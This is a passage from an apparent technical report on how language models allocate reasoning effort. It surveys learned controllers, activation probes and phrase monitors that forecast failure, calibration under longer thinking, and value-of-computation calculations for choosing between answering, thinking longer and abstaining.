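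PonderNet (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) treated the halting probability as an actual chance of stopping, and gave the answer from the round where it stopped instead of an average. With the same three numbers, it would stop after the first round with probability 0.2, after the second with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and after the third with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34. Early exit applies the same idea to layers. For example, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) attached small classifiers to several layers of a language model, so that it could answer from a lower layer when the classifier there was confident enough.

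These methods change the network. Snell and colleagues (2024) kept the network fixed and studied how best to use a given amount of computation on each mathematics problem. Revising one answer repeatedly worked best on easy problems, while a mix of revisions and separate attempts worked better on harder ones. Choosing the method by difficulty was up to about four times as efficient as generating many attempts and picking the best. On the hardest problems, nothing they tried helped much. They judged difficulty from 2,048 sampled answers to each problem and left that computation out of the comparison, so a real system would need a way to estimate difficulty with less computation. Budget forcing, which followed in 2025, can set the length of thinking but doesn't provide a way to choose the right length for a problem.

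#### MetaCtrl

In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to make that decision. Their controller has 4 billion weights and reads the thinking of another model, the reasoner, whose weights stay fixed. Whenever the reasoner finishes a paragraph, the controller either lets it continue or adds a short instruction to the text to be more concise, skip to the essential steps, or stop and answer.

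The controller learned by trial and error. Several attempts at a problem each earned a reward:

- 1 + 0.5*e* if the answer was right, where *e* ran from 0 for the longest right attempt to 1 for the shortest;
- −1 if the answer was wrong, whatever the length.

With a 7-billion-weight reasoner, the controller raised average accuracy on seven problem sets by 4.7 points and cut the number of tokens by 53.3%. On AIME24, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of only two problems, and average length fell from 10,570 tokens to 5,899. With a stronger 32-billion-weight reasoner, the controller cut tokens by 45.6% on four problem sets but didn't improve average accuracy (62.1%, compared with 62.3% without it). The weaker model may have had more bad thinking to cut.

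The controller adapted to difficulty, letting the reasoner continue 65.8% of the time on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 77.2% on the hardest. Larger general-purpose models made worse controllers, apparently because they hadn't had this training. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, shortened the thinking so much that accuracy on AIME24 fell from 50% to 30%. When Wen and colleagues doubled the reward's bonus for short answers, accuracy with their own controller was almost as low, at 30.7%.

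None of the four actions is to abstain. A wrong answer also earns the same reward after 500 tokens as after 20,000, so the controller gains nothing by stopping early on a problem that the reasoner will fail.

#### Agentic meta-reasoning

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a controller for much longer jobs, in which a system may call a model hundreds of times. Workers do the actual work, such as writing part of a proof, and the controller decides what they should do next. It works in a cycle of four stages:

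1. **Assess:** update a short summary of what the workers have established so far.
2. **Propose:** list possible next steps, without being told the remaining budget, so that promising but expensive ideas get onto the list.
3. **Evaluate:** choose the step that seems most worth its cost, given what is left of the budget.
4. **Dispatch:** write the workers' instructions and select the earlier results they should see, or stop and submit an answer.

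Everything the workers produce stays in memory, so the controller can use an older result instead of the latest one. The controller's own calls count against the budget.

Dahal and colleagues compared the four-stage controller with a simpler system that used the same workers but chose each action in a single call. One of their tests, ProgramBench, requires a system to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. With GPT-5.5, the four-stage controller improved from 64.1% to 71.5% as the budget rose from 400 to 1,200 calls, while the simpler system stayed near 64%. The simpler system tended to stop early and used only about 18% of its calls at the largest budget.

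The simpler system stopped early, and it also gained little from the extra calls it did make. With Opus 4.8, it made twice as many calls at the largest budget as at the smallest but scored less than 3 points higher. The four-stage controller did worse than the simpler system at 400 calls (56.6% compared with 62.7%) and overtook it only with more calls (67.2% compared with 65.3% at 1,200). At the largest budgets, the controller was ahead in all 12 combinations of model and test, though sometimes by less than a point.

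The researchers also separated finding a right answer from choosing it:

P(right answer submitted) = P(right answer found) × P(right answer submitted | right answer found)

The four-stage controller mostly improved the first factor. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it raised the share of runs that contained a correct proof by 20 percentage points on a set of olympiad problems. Its effect on the choice among the final candidates varied, and in one case the simpler system chose slightly better. So a system can use more computation to find a correct answer and still submit a wrong one, just as a vote selects a wrong answer when that answer is the most common.

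### OpenAI's run on about 4,000 open problems

In October 2026 OpenAI published the results of giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release contained 722 papers on 372 of the problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

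The average result took about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's slower and more thorough service. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this means 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If the problems that produced nothing took as much computation as the successes, including them raises the cost per result about elevenfold, to roughly $1,000 to $11,000. OpenAI had spent far more, millions of dollars in computing, on one earlier problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

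Mathematics is unusually suited to this approach because a computer can check a proof. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. People must check the rest carefully. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error broke an argument in one of the withdrawn papers and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026).

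The model fully solved about 6% of the problems, close to the 5% in the calculation above, but this doesn't imply that 45 attempts at each would solve 90% of them. A single failure doesn't show whether more attempts or more time would help. Some of the unsolved problems may have a fair chance of being solved on the next attempt, and some may have almost no chance in three hours but a good one in three hundred. Others may need an idea that this model would never find.

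If a model fails a problem *k* times in a row, a success rate of *p* per attempt is hard to believe when (1 − *p*)^*k*, the chance of that many failures, is below 0.05. One failure rules out only rates above 95%. After 45 failures, rates above about 6.4% are ruled out, but a model with a 5% chance per attempt would still fail all 45 about one time in ten. These figures apply only to attempts of the same kind, not to attempts with a larger budget, a different method or a hint.

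Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) lists two of OpenAI's own results that needed more than the standard procedure, a case of the Hodge conjecture and the work on the zeta function. The second proved that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, whereas the Riemann hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. That was not the limit of what AI could do with the problem, since Alpöge released the full proof within seven weeks. He used a different model and guided its approach, so a larger budget was at most part of the difference.

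## What a model can tell about its chances before and during reasoning

OpenAI's model produced no paper on about nine in ten of the open problems it attempted. Most of that computation could have gone elsewhere if something had shown in advance which problems those were. While a model works on a question, it would help to know:

- whether its present answer is right
- whether it will reach a right answer within its present budget
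- whether a larger budget or a tool would change the result

Knowing one of these isn't enough to determine the others. Even a perfect forecast of success within fifty tokens would give the ten-digit multiplication and the schoolteacher's birthday the same low score, although a larger budget could help only with the multiplication.

Research on this usually starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. They also trained models to forecast whether they would answer a question correctly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes later work that extended such predictions to whether a chain of thought will succeed and whether an intermediate answer is right.

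### Forecasts from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a forecast in models' activations, the lists of numbers that the layers compute. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations but doesn't change the model. Their probe works as follows:

1. Give the model many questions, and record the activations in one layer at the last token of each question, before the model writes anything.
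2. Grade the answers. Average the activations over the questions the model got right to get *r*, and over those it got wrong to get *q*.
3. Take the difference *w* = *r* − *q* as the direction that leads from failure to success.
4. Score a new question with activations *h* by how far it lies along that direction from the midpoint *m* of the two averages:

score = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but if they had only two, with *r* = (3, 1) and *q* = (1, 1), a question with activations (2.6, 4) would score 0.6, which puts it on the side of success.

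The scores were judged by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

They found the direction using trivia questions and then tested it on other kinds. The table gives the range of AUROC across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It also gives results for each model's stated confidence and for a separate program that was trained on that model's trivia record and saw only the text of the question.

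| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

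The program that saw only the text was about as good as the probe on trivia but mostly worse elsewhere, so the activations contain information about the model's abilities that isn't in the wording of the question. Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and the probe gave those questions especially low scores. The probe also made confident mistakes, such as giving a high score to a question about A. A. Milne's year of birth, which the model got wrong by ten years.

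The probe performed close to chance on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent success at facts and success at arithmetic differently. But the trivia direction worked well on simple sums, so the important difference may be whether the answer takes several steps. The models got only 10.7 to 44.3% of the word problems right, whereas the much smaller model that Ghosal and colleagues tested got 82% with thinking. The models in the probe study probably wrote little or no working, so this result is weak evidence about forecasts for models that think.

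The probe usually did better than the model's stated confidence, but on simple sums the largest model's stated confidence did better (0.91, compared with 0.84). *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a probe on answers already given, where the probe scored 0.85 and the model's own assessment 0.74. So a researcher with access to the activations can often judge a model's chances better from them than from its stated confidence.

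### Probes trained on mathematics

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) got much better results on mathematics in *Stop Before You Fail*. They mixed problems from several competitions and trained simple classifiers on activations at the last token of the question. For four open thinking models, the classifiers predicted whether the model would solve a problem with 96.7 to 98.9% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

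This is compatible with the failure on GSM8K, because Zhang and colleagues trained on mathematics and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each set of questions. Each probe did reasonably well on the set it was trained on, but the probes' directions were mostly unrelated. A direction found on trivia can therefore miss a signal that a classifier trained on mathematics would detect.

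The mixture of problems probably helped too. If some competitions are much harder than others, a classifier can do well by recognising problems from the harder ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested within GSM8K alone, accuracy ranged from 70.1% to 89.0%. They acknowledge that their classifiers may partly detect difficulty.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show how mixing questions from different sources can make a probe's accuracy misleading. They trained a probe to tell which of three types of reasoning a question needed, and it was right every time. But each type came from a different set of questions. When they removed the information about the source, the number of answer options and the length of the reply, accuracy fell to chance. This was almost inevitable, because removing the information about the source also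 removed the information about the type of reasoning. The experiment shows that a probe can identify a question's source perfectly, but it doesn't show that probes that predict success do so.

Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility for their own classifiers. Predicting from the source alone was 63.4 to 66.7% accurate, and predicting from surface features such as length and mathematical notation was 55.6 to 71.6% accurate, so neither explains most of the result. They also trained classifiers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and these flagged at least 90% of the GSM8K and AIME problems that the models failed. This is limited evidence that the classifiers work on these benchmarks, because the paper doesn't report how many solvable problems they flagged. A classifier that had learned mainly from failures could score 100% by flagging everything.

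#### What happens to the forecast when the budget changes

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each of gpt-oss-20b's three effort settings. Each probe predicts whether the most common of the model's five answers at that setting will be right.

| Effort | Mathematics problems solved | AUROC of a linear probe | AUROC of a small neural network |
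|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear forecasts were worse when the model thought longer. This makes sense if the activations at the end of the question mostly reflect what the model can do immediately, while success at high effort also depends on steps it hasn't taken yet. The neural network's forecasts recovered at high effort, which suggests that some of the information is still there in a less simple form. But the network did much worse than the linear probe when Lugoloobi and colleagues had both predict the exact success rate instead of a yes or no.

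They also compared which problems models and people find hard, using problems from a school competition. Probes predicted how hard students found a problem (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.87) much better than how often the model would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). gpt-oss-20b also wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

### Signs of failure in the model's words

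A monitor can also read the thinking as it appears. Zhang and colleagues collected the conversational phrases that each model used while thinking, such as "wait", "exactly" and "I'm not 100% sure". They kept the phrases whose frequency best predicted whether the answer was right, and sorted them into confident and uncertain phrases.

When uncertain phrases outnumbered confident ones near the end of the thinking, the final answer was wrong every time in all four models. When confident phrases were in the majority, the answer was right 80.2 to 97.6% of the time, depending on the model.

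To forecast failure earlier, they divided the thinking into 50 stages and measured the density of uncertain and confident phrases in each. Their better indicator is the share of stages so far in which uncertain phrases were denser. If it exceeds a threshold, the monitor predicts failure. For one model this worked well after only 2% of the thinking, though a live monitor can't identify that point because the total length isn't yet known. The indicator also depends on the exact list of phrases. With half of them removed at random, average accuracy fell from 85.1% to 67.2%.

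Zhang and colleagues built two monitors from these signals:

- **The phrase monitor** stops the thinking when it predicts failure. It then asks the question again, with a note that the question is beyond the model's ability and a request for a short outline of an approach.
- **The activation monitor** makes its prediction before any thinking. If it expects failure, it makes the reply begin with a statement that the model can't fully solve the problem but can outline an approach.

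The monitors reportedly reduced token use by 62.7 to 93.6%, but those figures cover only problems that the model got wrong, and only the better monitor for each model. The table shows the savings for both monitors with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Phrase monitor, failed problems | Phrase monitor, all problems | Activation monitor, failed problems | Activation monitor, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
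| GPT-oss-20B | 62.7% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 5.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 37.7% | 8.9% | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.4% | 39.5% | 86.2% | 42.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.4% | 16.5% | 93.6% | 27.9% |

The activation monitor saved little on GPT-oss-20B because the model sometimes began the outline, rejected the statement that it couldn't solve the problem, and started again.

The monitors reduced accuracy by at most 3.1 percentage points. With three of the models, the phrase monitor flagged every failed problem and no solved ones. That perfect separation is hard to reconcile with the 86.2% accuracy of the same indicator when Zhang and colleagues used separate problems for choosing phrases, setting thresholds and testing. The 86.2% figure is probably a better guide to performance on new problems.

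Asking the models directly was much less useful. When told to admit if a problem was too hard, they never abstained on the problems they failed. When Zhang and colleagues used Kadavath's method to ask GPT-oss-20B whether its own answers were true, it rejected 46% of the wrong ones but also 57% of the right ones.

Activations during reasoning also contain information, but a model may not be able to use it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that activations showed early signs of error that were absent from the text, but four attempts to use these signs to correct the reasoning failed. Signs of error partway through also don't necessarily mean that the final answer will be wrong. *HSRM* (2026) points out that the model may be considering a wrong hypothesis that it will later drop.

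### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

A model that settles on a wrong approach early should show the clearest signs of failure near the start, while in one that never settles, the signs should build up. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) call these committed failure and persistent uncertainty in *How Language Models Fail*. To test for them, they took measures of the models' token probabilities, such as the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and averaged them over the first 128, 256 or more tokens. They trained a classifier to predict failure from these averages, then did the same with the whole text. They classed a case as committed if an early stretch predicted failure better than the whole text did, and as persistent if the whole text was always better.

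Of 23 combinations of model and question set, 14 were committed and nine were persistent. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was committed on GSM8K but persistent on the harder problems of MATH-500.

The distinction matters for voting. Early commitment can make the vote misleading, because the model may give the same wrong answer on every attempt. If the model remains uncertain, its answers should vary, and the disagreement would be a useful warning.

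The evidence that these are two distinct processes is fairly weak. Thoria and colleagues emphasise that an early stretch did better in all 14 committed cases, but they had defined committed cases that way. The average advantage was also small, 0.013 on a scale where a perfect classifier scores 1. And the labels describe a model's record on a whole set of questions, so a system can't use them to detect whether the model has committed too early on a particular question. Detecting this wouldn't settle whether to continue either, since a model might commit early to a bad method, which more thinking could correct, or to a misremembered date, which it probably couldn't.

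### Whether thinking makes confidence more accurate

Studies disagree about whether longer thinking makes a model's stated confidence better calibrated. Most of them measure expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), and gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 right (50%). The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 9 points.

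The best evidence that thinking improves calibration comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six thinking models with versions that don't think at length, on six sets of questions. The thinking models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement. On one set of factual questions, the thinking version of a GLM model was less accurate than the ordinary version (57.0% compared with 64.0%), but its calibration error was 3.7 points lower and its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably.

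In one example, a model had the correct answer, the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, throughout. Its confidence rose when it recalled another of his reforms, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out. Calibration generally improved as the thinking went on, and got significantly worse when Yoon and colleagues removed steps like these. Prompting the models to reason about their own confidence helped much less.

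Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in whether the model uses thinking. Comparing Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off would be cleaner, because both modes use the same weights. But the published figures for its thinking mode are identical to those of another model, QwQ, on every measure, so one set is probably a copying error.

Several studies of longer thinking found the opposite. According to *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. The models also became more confident on questions they got wrong at every effort level. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern when gpt-oss-20b became more confident in a date as it reasoned.

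In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in statements about climate science. Its average overconfidence rose from 6 to 21.3 points when its reasoning budget was raised from zero to 384 tokens. However, this measures how closely the model matched the experts' confidence, not how well it knew when its own answers were right.

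Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, also argue that long thinking causes overconfidence, but their results don't support this. They gave an 8-billion-weight model 47 trick questions, and its calibration error fell from 10.4 points with light thinking to 1.5 with heavy thinking. They also report that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points at every thinking budget. These results can't both be true, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

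*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that when models chose how long to think, longer thinking went with lower accuracy but also with lower stated confidence, particularly in DeepSeek-R1, so their confidence partly reflected the difficulty they were having. Calibration got slightly worse only in smaller models that wrote more than 10,000 tokens.

As with recall, the studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared thinking with little or none, and some thinking gives a model a chance to consider alternatives. The studies that found harm mostly increased the thinking budget of a model that could already think. But Gemini's overconfidence grew within its first few hundred tokens, so the amount of thinking can't be the whole explanation. It probably also matters whether the extra thinking checks the answer or just repeats the arguments for it.

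### Whether more thinking or a new fact would help

Good calibration would show how likely the present answer is to be right, but not what to do if it is probably wrong. Lugoloobi and colleagues' separate probes for different effort levels suggest a way to decide. More thinking looks worthwhile if the forecast for a problem rises from 30% at low effort to 85% at high effort, but not if it rises only from 5% to 6%. The researchers used such forecasts to choose among models and effort settings, and on one set of mathematics problems they matched the accuracy of the best option at about 70% lower cost. However, the forecasts were least reliable at high effort, and low forecasts at both levels wouldn't distinguish between the schoolteacher's birthday, the hashed password and the train with no distance.

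Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, come closest to distinguishing when a model needs more thought from when it needs more information. They stopped small models partway through a problem and let them continue several times from the same point. They called the difficulty an execution bottleneck if at least one continuation succeeded, and a knowledge bottleneck if none did.

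They then tried different ways of helping models that were stuck on a knowledge bottleneck. Adding a phrase such as "Wait, let me double-check" helped a little, and a hint meant for a different problem barely helped. A relevant hint from a stronger model helped much more, even though it didn't give away the answer. Phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" were common even in the smallest models' output, but larger models benefited more from them. So a model that often expresses doubt may have little ability to resolve it by thinking.

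These categories don't quite match missing facts and computation failures. The main experiment used eight continuations from each point, and a model with a 5% chance of success would fail all eight about two times in three. Many knowledge bottlenecks could therefore be problems the model would solve with more attempts. The hint might also supply a theorem the model could have derived with a larger budget.

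Lee and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to ask stronger models for help. To test whether it asked at the right moments, they split its attempts at 50 problems into two branches at every point where it asked. In one branch the model received the reply, and in the other it had to keep thinking for up to 512 more tokens. The reply raised the chance of success by an average of 5.3 percentage points, while the extra thinking made almost no difference.

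So a model can learn to ask for help at points where a little more thinking is useless. But Lee and colleagues don't report the same comparison for points where the model chose to keep thinking, so we can't tell whether extra thinking would have been more useful there. A budget much larger than 512 tokens might also have helped. The stronger models could contribute reasoning as well as facts, so a useful reply doesn't show that a fact was missing.

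A direct test would take questions that a model fails with a small reasoning budget and retry each one twice, once with a much larger budget and once with a fact that the model couldn't have derived. Researchers could then check whether the activations or text from the first failed attempt predict which remedy works. None of these studies ran this test, so there is still no good evidence that any signal separates questions that need more thinking from questions that need a new fact.

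## How to choose between answering, thinking longer and abstaining

A model has to respond to a question even when nothing shows whether the question needs more thinking or a new fact. Whether it should answer, think longer or abstain depends on how likely each outcome is, how much a right answer helps, how much a wrong answer harms, and how much time and compute more thinking takes. If we put numbers on these, we can calculate which to choose. The best response can differ between two questions even if the model is equally confident on both.

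### The break-even confidence

Suppose a model has finished thinking and can only answer or abstain. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If the model is right with probability *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, the break-even confidence, so the model should answer when its confidence is above *t* and abstain when it is below. The value of *t* is 0.5 if a wrong answer loses 1 point, 0.75 if it loses 3, and 0.9 if it loses 9. If wrong answers lose no points, *t* is zero and the model should always guess.

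Abstaining can also have some value, for instance if a person then answers the question. If a right answer scores *R*, a wrong one −*W* and an abstention *A*, the break-even confidence is (*A* + *W*)/(*R* + *W*). With *R* = 1 and *W* = 3, increasing *A* from 0 to 0.2 raises the break-even confidence from 0.75 to 0.8.

The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject inputs. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, Chow's model assigns one penalty to a mistake and another to abstaining, and the best classifier abstains when the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for abstaining. In our example, an abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer and a mistake scores 4 points less. The model should therefore abstain if 4 × (1 − *p*) is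 more than 1, which again means when its confidence *p* is below 0.75.

### The value of more thinking

Now suppose the model can think for longer. A wrong answer loses 3 points, and the model has a confidence of 0.6 in its answer to each of two questions. One is a counting problem, and the model's first answer is 220. The other asks where the village schoolteacher was born. The model never learned this, so it guesses the village where the teacher worked. Answering either question immediately has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better than answering, but thinking longer might be better than both.

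The standard way to decide is to calculate the value of computation, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a formula for it that we can write as

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max E[*U*(*a*)|*b*′]] − max E[*U*(*a*)|*b*] − cost(*c*)

The symbols mean:

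- *c* is a possible computation, such as another thousand tokens of thinking, and cost(*c*) is its cost.
- *b* is what the model believes now, and *b*′ is what it will believe after the computation. The outer E averages over the beliefs that the computation might lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
- *a* is an action, in this case answering or abstaining, and *U*(*a*) is its score. The inner E is the expected score of an action given the model's beliefs, and "max" picks the action with the highest expected score.

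The value of computation is therefore the expected score of the best action after thinking, minus the expected score of the best action now, minus the penalty for thinking. For both questions, the best action now is to abstain, which scores 0.

Suppose the model loses 0.05 points for thinking longer. On the counting problem, it can check its argument, which is equally likely to raise its confidence in 220 to 0.96 or lower it to 0.24. On the birthplace question, it can only reconsider what it knows about the region, which is equally likely to move its confidence to 0.65 or 0.55.

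| | Counting problem | Birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Confidence after thinking | 0.96 or 0.24 | 0.65 or 0.55 |
| Best action after thinking | answer at 0.96, abstain at 0.24 | abstain either way |
| Expected score of that action | 0.84 or 0 | 0 either way |
| Average | 0.42 | 0 |
| Value after paying for the thinking | **0.37** | **−0.05** |

The model should think about the counting problem and abstain on the birthplace straight away, although its confidence is the same for both. Thinking about the birthplace would slightly change its confidence but not its decision, so the 0.05 would be wasted.

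Schut and Wooldridge's *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* describes the general procedure, in which the agent keeps performing the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive value, and then acts. Their example is a chief executive who can close factories now or run a simulation first. In this report's terms, the simulation is worth running only if it might change the decision and the delay wouldn't do too much harm.

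In both of our cases, the average confidence after thinking is still 0.6 because we assumed the thinking only checks an existing answer. Thinking can also produce a better answer. Suppose that whenever the check goes badly, the model finds its mistake and reaches a new answer with a confidence of 0.9. It would then score 0.6 in those cases instead of 0, and the value of thinking would rise from 0.37 to 0.67.

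### Training a model to think only when it helps

The calculation requires a forecast of what thinking will do, which is hard to make for each question. De Sabbata and colleagues instead used the idea to train models. They rewarded each chain of thought by

log P(*y*|*z*, *x*) − log P(*y*|*x*) − *γ* × *l*(*z*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* the right answer, *z* the chain of thought and *l*(*z*) its length in tokens. P is the model's own probability for the right answer, with or without the chain of thought. The number *γ* sets how much each token reduces the reward. A chain therefore earns a high reward if it makes the right answer much more likely without being long.

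The models generated four chains of thought for each question in school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The researchers kept those with above-average rewards, trained the models on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. They compared the results with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on chains of thought of any length that lead to right answers.

| Model | Tokens written, STaR | Tokens written, new method | Accuracy, STaR | Accuracy, new method |
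|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 223 | 171 | 47.4% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 215 | 146 | 61.9% | 63.5% |

The accuracy figures are averages that the researchers rescaled. The savings in tokens are clear, but the gains in accuracy are so small that they could be due to chance. The models also wrote less on questions they could answer without thinking than on those they couldn't, so they had learned more than just to be brief.

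These models wrote a few hundred tokens at most, while today's thinking models may write tens of thousands. The reward also differs from the value of computation in two ways. It is calculated after the fact, using the right answer, whereas a model has to decide beforehand whether to think. It also leaves out abstention. In the counting problem, thinking leads the model to give up on 220 half of the time, and so avoid an answer with an expected score of −2.04. De Sabbata and colleagues' reward gives no credit for that unless the thinking also makes the right answer more likely.

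### When thinking inflates confidence

So far we have assumed that the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose instead that the model thinks about the birthplace and generates several reasons why a teacher would probably work where they were born. Its confidence rises to 0.85, but such guesses are still right only 60% of the time. Since 0.85 is above the break-even confidence, the model answers. Its expected score would be 0.40 if the confidence were accurate, but it is actually −0.6, or −0.65 after subtracting 0.05 for the thinking. Abstaining at the start would have scored 0.

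If the model can predict that thinking will raise its confidence, it will also misjudge whether to think. It would value thinking at 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, almost as much as for the counting problem. Inflated confidence can therefore lead the model to mistake a missing fact for a problem that needs more work.

There is a way to catch this. If a model's confidence in a particular answer is calibrated, we can't expect it to rise or fall on average as the model thinks. If you already know that an hour's thought will leave you 85% sure that the teacher was born in the village, and you trust that future judgement, you should be 85% sure now. Developers could therefore record a model's confidence in the same answer before and after thinking, over many questions. A consistent rise would show that its confidence was too low before, too high after, or both, and the share of right answers would show which.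 (The test doesn't work if the model switches to a different answer, because thinking can find answers that really are better.)

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Similarly, if a language model's confidence is reliable on mathematics but inflated on obscure facts, it might help to require a higher stated confidence before the model answers questions about facts. The system would need to be able to tell which kind of question it has.

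### Why looking one step ahead isn't enough

Suppose that checking the counting problem takes four steps, each reducing the payoff by 0.05, and that the model's confidence stays at 0.6 until the last step, when it moves to 0.96 or 0.24. If the model considers only the next step, thinking appears to lose 0.05, so the model abstains. But all four steps together have an expected net gain of 0.42 − 0.20 = 0.22, and the check would be worthwhile with up to eight steps. Proofs are often like this, because most of the argument may be in place before the model can tell whether it works.

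The same problem can arise when every step provides some evidence. Suppose each step raises or lowers the model's confidence by 0.15 with equal probability. One step takes it from 0.60 to either 0.75 or 0.45. Answering at 0.75 only breaks even, so the step, considered alone, again seems to be worth −0.05. But a second step from 0.75 leads to 0.90 half the time, and answering there is worth 0.60. Taking the first step, and the second only if the first raises confidence, is worth 0.075 overall.

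Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, call the rule that looks only one step ahead myopic, and say it tends to stop too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They prove two results that show when to trust it:

- If the myopic rule says to continue, continuing is the best choice.
- If the myopic rule says to stop now, and would also say so in every situation that further thinking could lead to, stopping is the best choice.

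The second result covers the birthplace example if no amount of thinking could raise the model's confidence to 0.75. It doesn't cover the four-step check, because the myopic rule's decision would change after the third step.

Short-sighted rules can still work well in practice. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) called the single-step assumption "untenable in general", but their Othello program used it and beat a standard search program that examined many more positions. An improved version, described in Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (posted 2013), won six of eight games against a program that searched six moves deep, while examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million.

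#### Limits on how much thinking can be worth

A model can put bounds on the value of thinking without forecasting every step. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the benefit of the best sequence of computations, before any penalty for computing, lies between the benefit of a single computation and the benefit of perfect information, as long as more computation improves decisions on average. If the model could know for certain whether 220 was right, it would answer and score 1 in 60% of cases and abstain in the rest, for an average of 0.6. In the four-step check, a single step has no benefit, so the bounds are 0 and 0.6. The true benefit is 0.42.

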